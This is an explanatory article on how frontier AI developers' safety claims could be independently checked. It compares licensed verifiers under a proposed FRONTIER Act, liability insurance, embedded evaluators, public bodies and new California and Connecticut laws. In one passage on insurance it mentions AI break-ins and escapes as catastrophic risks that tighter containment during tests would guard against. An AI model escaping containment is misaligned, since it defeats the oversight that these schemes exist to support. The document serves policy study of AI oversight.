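
The levels would make it harder for a developer to present a brief, shallow test as proof that nothing is wrong. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and a conclusion would expire automatically once its main assumptions stopped being true. Automatic expiry addresses a weakness of credit ratings, which often stayed high long after the evidence had changed.

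To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of their financial ties, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and industry. It leaves open who should pay for audits, saying only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have their own interest in more audits taking place.

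### Licensed verifiers

Under the leading proposal in Congress, the government would license private verifiers and developers would choose among them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets different duties for larger and smaller developers.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
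| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | The same audit, plus a licensed verifier's report on whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

A developer could make its yearly audit easier to pass by loosening its own framework, just as a low forecast is easier for a firm to beat. The bill limits this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements and by making developers publish their reasons for any major change.

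The bill would also reduce selective coverage. Developers would have to publish the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment they do under their frameworks, though they could redact trade secrets and security details. They could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for knowingly misleading statements in these reports, but the bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so verifiers would have to catch sincere optimism.

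In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) objects that verifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient, as rating agencies competed for issuers' business. Licensing might not prevent this. He argues that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would have much less need for private ones. His argument seems overstated, since a regulator can re-examine a small sample of verifiers' work without having the staff to do all of that work itself.

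Supporters of competing verifiers reply that reputation and the threat of losing a licence would keep verifiers honest. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer could avoid such verifiers and still prefer one that is likely to approve its systems. King's stronger argument is that the Commerce Department could shut down a verifier for biased or shoddy work. Fathom likewise stresses that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Both also like that the bill would let verifiers improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law.

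The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from leniency more when the leniency is more likely to be discovered. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million for approving safeguards it knows to be inadequate, and there is a 1% chance that a disaster exposes it. By the reasoning in Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies, its licence would have to be worth at least $500 million in future business to deter it. If near misses could also expose it, raising the chance to 20%, $25 million would be enough. The bill's requirement that developers report serious safety incidents within 72 hours may therefore do a lot to deter leniency.

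A verifier could keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rule would reward candour, but it may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable problem, which would make their warnings less informative.

The standard they must apply is also loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a generous forecast of the benefits could justify a lot of risk.

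### Making insurers do the checking

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the harm a developer causes loses money if it judges the risk too leniently. It could hire the same experts a verifier would, charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, and make cover conditional on safety improvements. Policies would usually last a year and cover the whole company, and a major new training run would prompt a fresh assessment.

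He argues that his scheme draws support from the history of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing body that supporters of private verifiers often cite. Fire insurers backed it in the 1890s because they paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but their customers want rigorous testing because they are usually the ones at risk. By contrast, many of the people an AI system might harm have never bought anything from its developer.

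Insurance works much less well for the largest harms, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. An insurer with $10 billion to pay claims, for example, can lose only $10 billion, however large the harm.

| | 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion in harm | 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone | $10 million | $1 billion | $1.01 billion |
| To the insurer | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

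The insurer's expected cost is about 2% of the expected harm. If the developer halved the chance of the larger disaster, society would gain $500 million a year on average, but the insurer would save only $5 million, so it would have little reason to insist on the reduction.

Weil accepts this limit. For risks beyond what insurers can pay, he would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do. Another of his proposals is to award punitive damages after near misses. He adds that the precautions that prevent insurable harm, such as tighter containment during tests, also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for break-ins and escapes, but a precaution that matters only in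 an extreme scenario would do little to lower the premium.

Insurers can also make honest mistakes, as AIG did about CDOs. An insurer with money at stake has less reason to favour its client, but it still lacks data on rare disasters. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and that they can charge more when they have little evidence.

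Insurers and licensed verifiers may need each other. Freedman and Hadfield say insurers have no trusted outside assessment for pricing catastrophic AI risk, and that licensed verifiers would provide one. Insurers could also hire the verifiers, which would solve the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own assessors, at least for harms the insurers can afford to cover.

### Embedded evaluators and public bodies

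Another option is placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. It should do more than any other proposal to close the gap in access. But daily contact can make evaluators sympathetic to the developer, and analysts became more optimistic after the JOBS Act relaxed the limits on contact. Those analysts' employers were earning fees from the companies, so evaluators with independent funding may resist this influence better. A developer can also end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

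A public body does not depend on fees from the developers it assesses. The American government already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops tests for advanced AI but has no regulatory powers. King wants Congress to expand it to supply shared methods to government and industry. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have given it $100 million a year. A government could also use such a body to assign verifiers to developers, the remedy reformers once proposed for credit ratings. This would prevent developers from shopping for lenient verifiers. However, officials can face political pressure, and good engineers can earn far more in industry.

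### The law at the end of 2026

California has a voluntary scheme for independent verifiers. The bill behind it, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026, according to the legislature's record, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although Weil wrote in July that it had failed. The law lacks the protection from lawsuits that earlier versions offered developers. An early version gave them immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later one let courts presume that developers of certified AI had taken reasonable care, but legislators dropped that too.

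Under the final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency must set out by 1 January 2028 how assessors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and how they can lose that status, for instance over conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm, the fact that it was audited is relevant but doesn't decide the case. GovBuddy's own summary of the bill still describes a safety commission that legislators had removed.

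A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly audits. Verifiers paid this way still have a reason to please the client because they hope for repeat business, as do rating agencies that charge upfront fees.

A second California law covers audits that check whether AI systems comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. Earlier versions also banned them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law dropped that ban, so it falls short of the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

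Connecticut went further than California in one respect, according to Weil. Its law creates a pilot program in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It has been with two House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It will lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it by early January. Democrats won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and King has suggested two changes the new Congress could make if it revives the bill. A company that spends over $10 billion on AI but has no revenue would currently be exempt from the verifier requirement, so he would let either revenue or spending trigger it. He would also let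 officials lower the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model, in case developers learn to build dangerous models with less.
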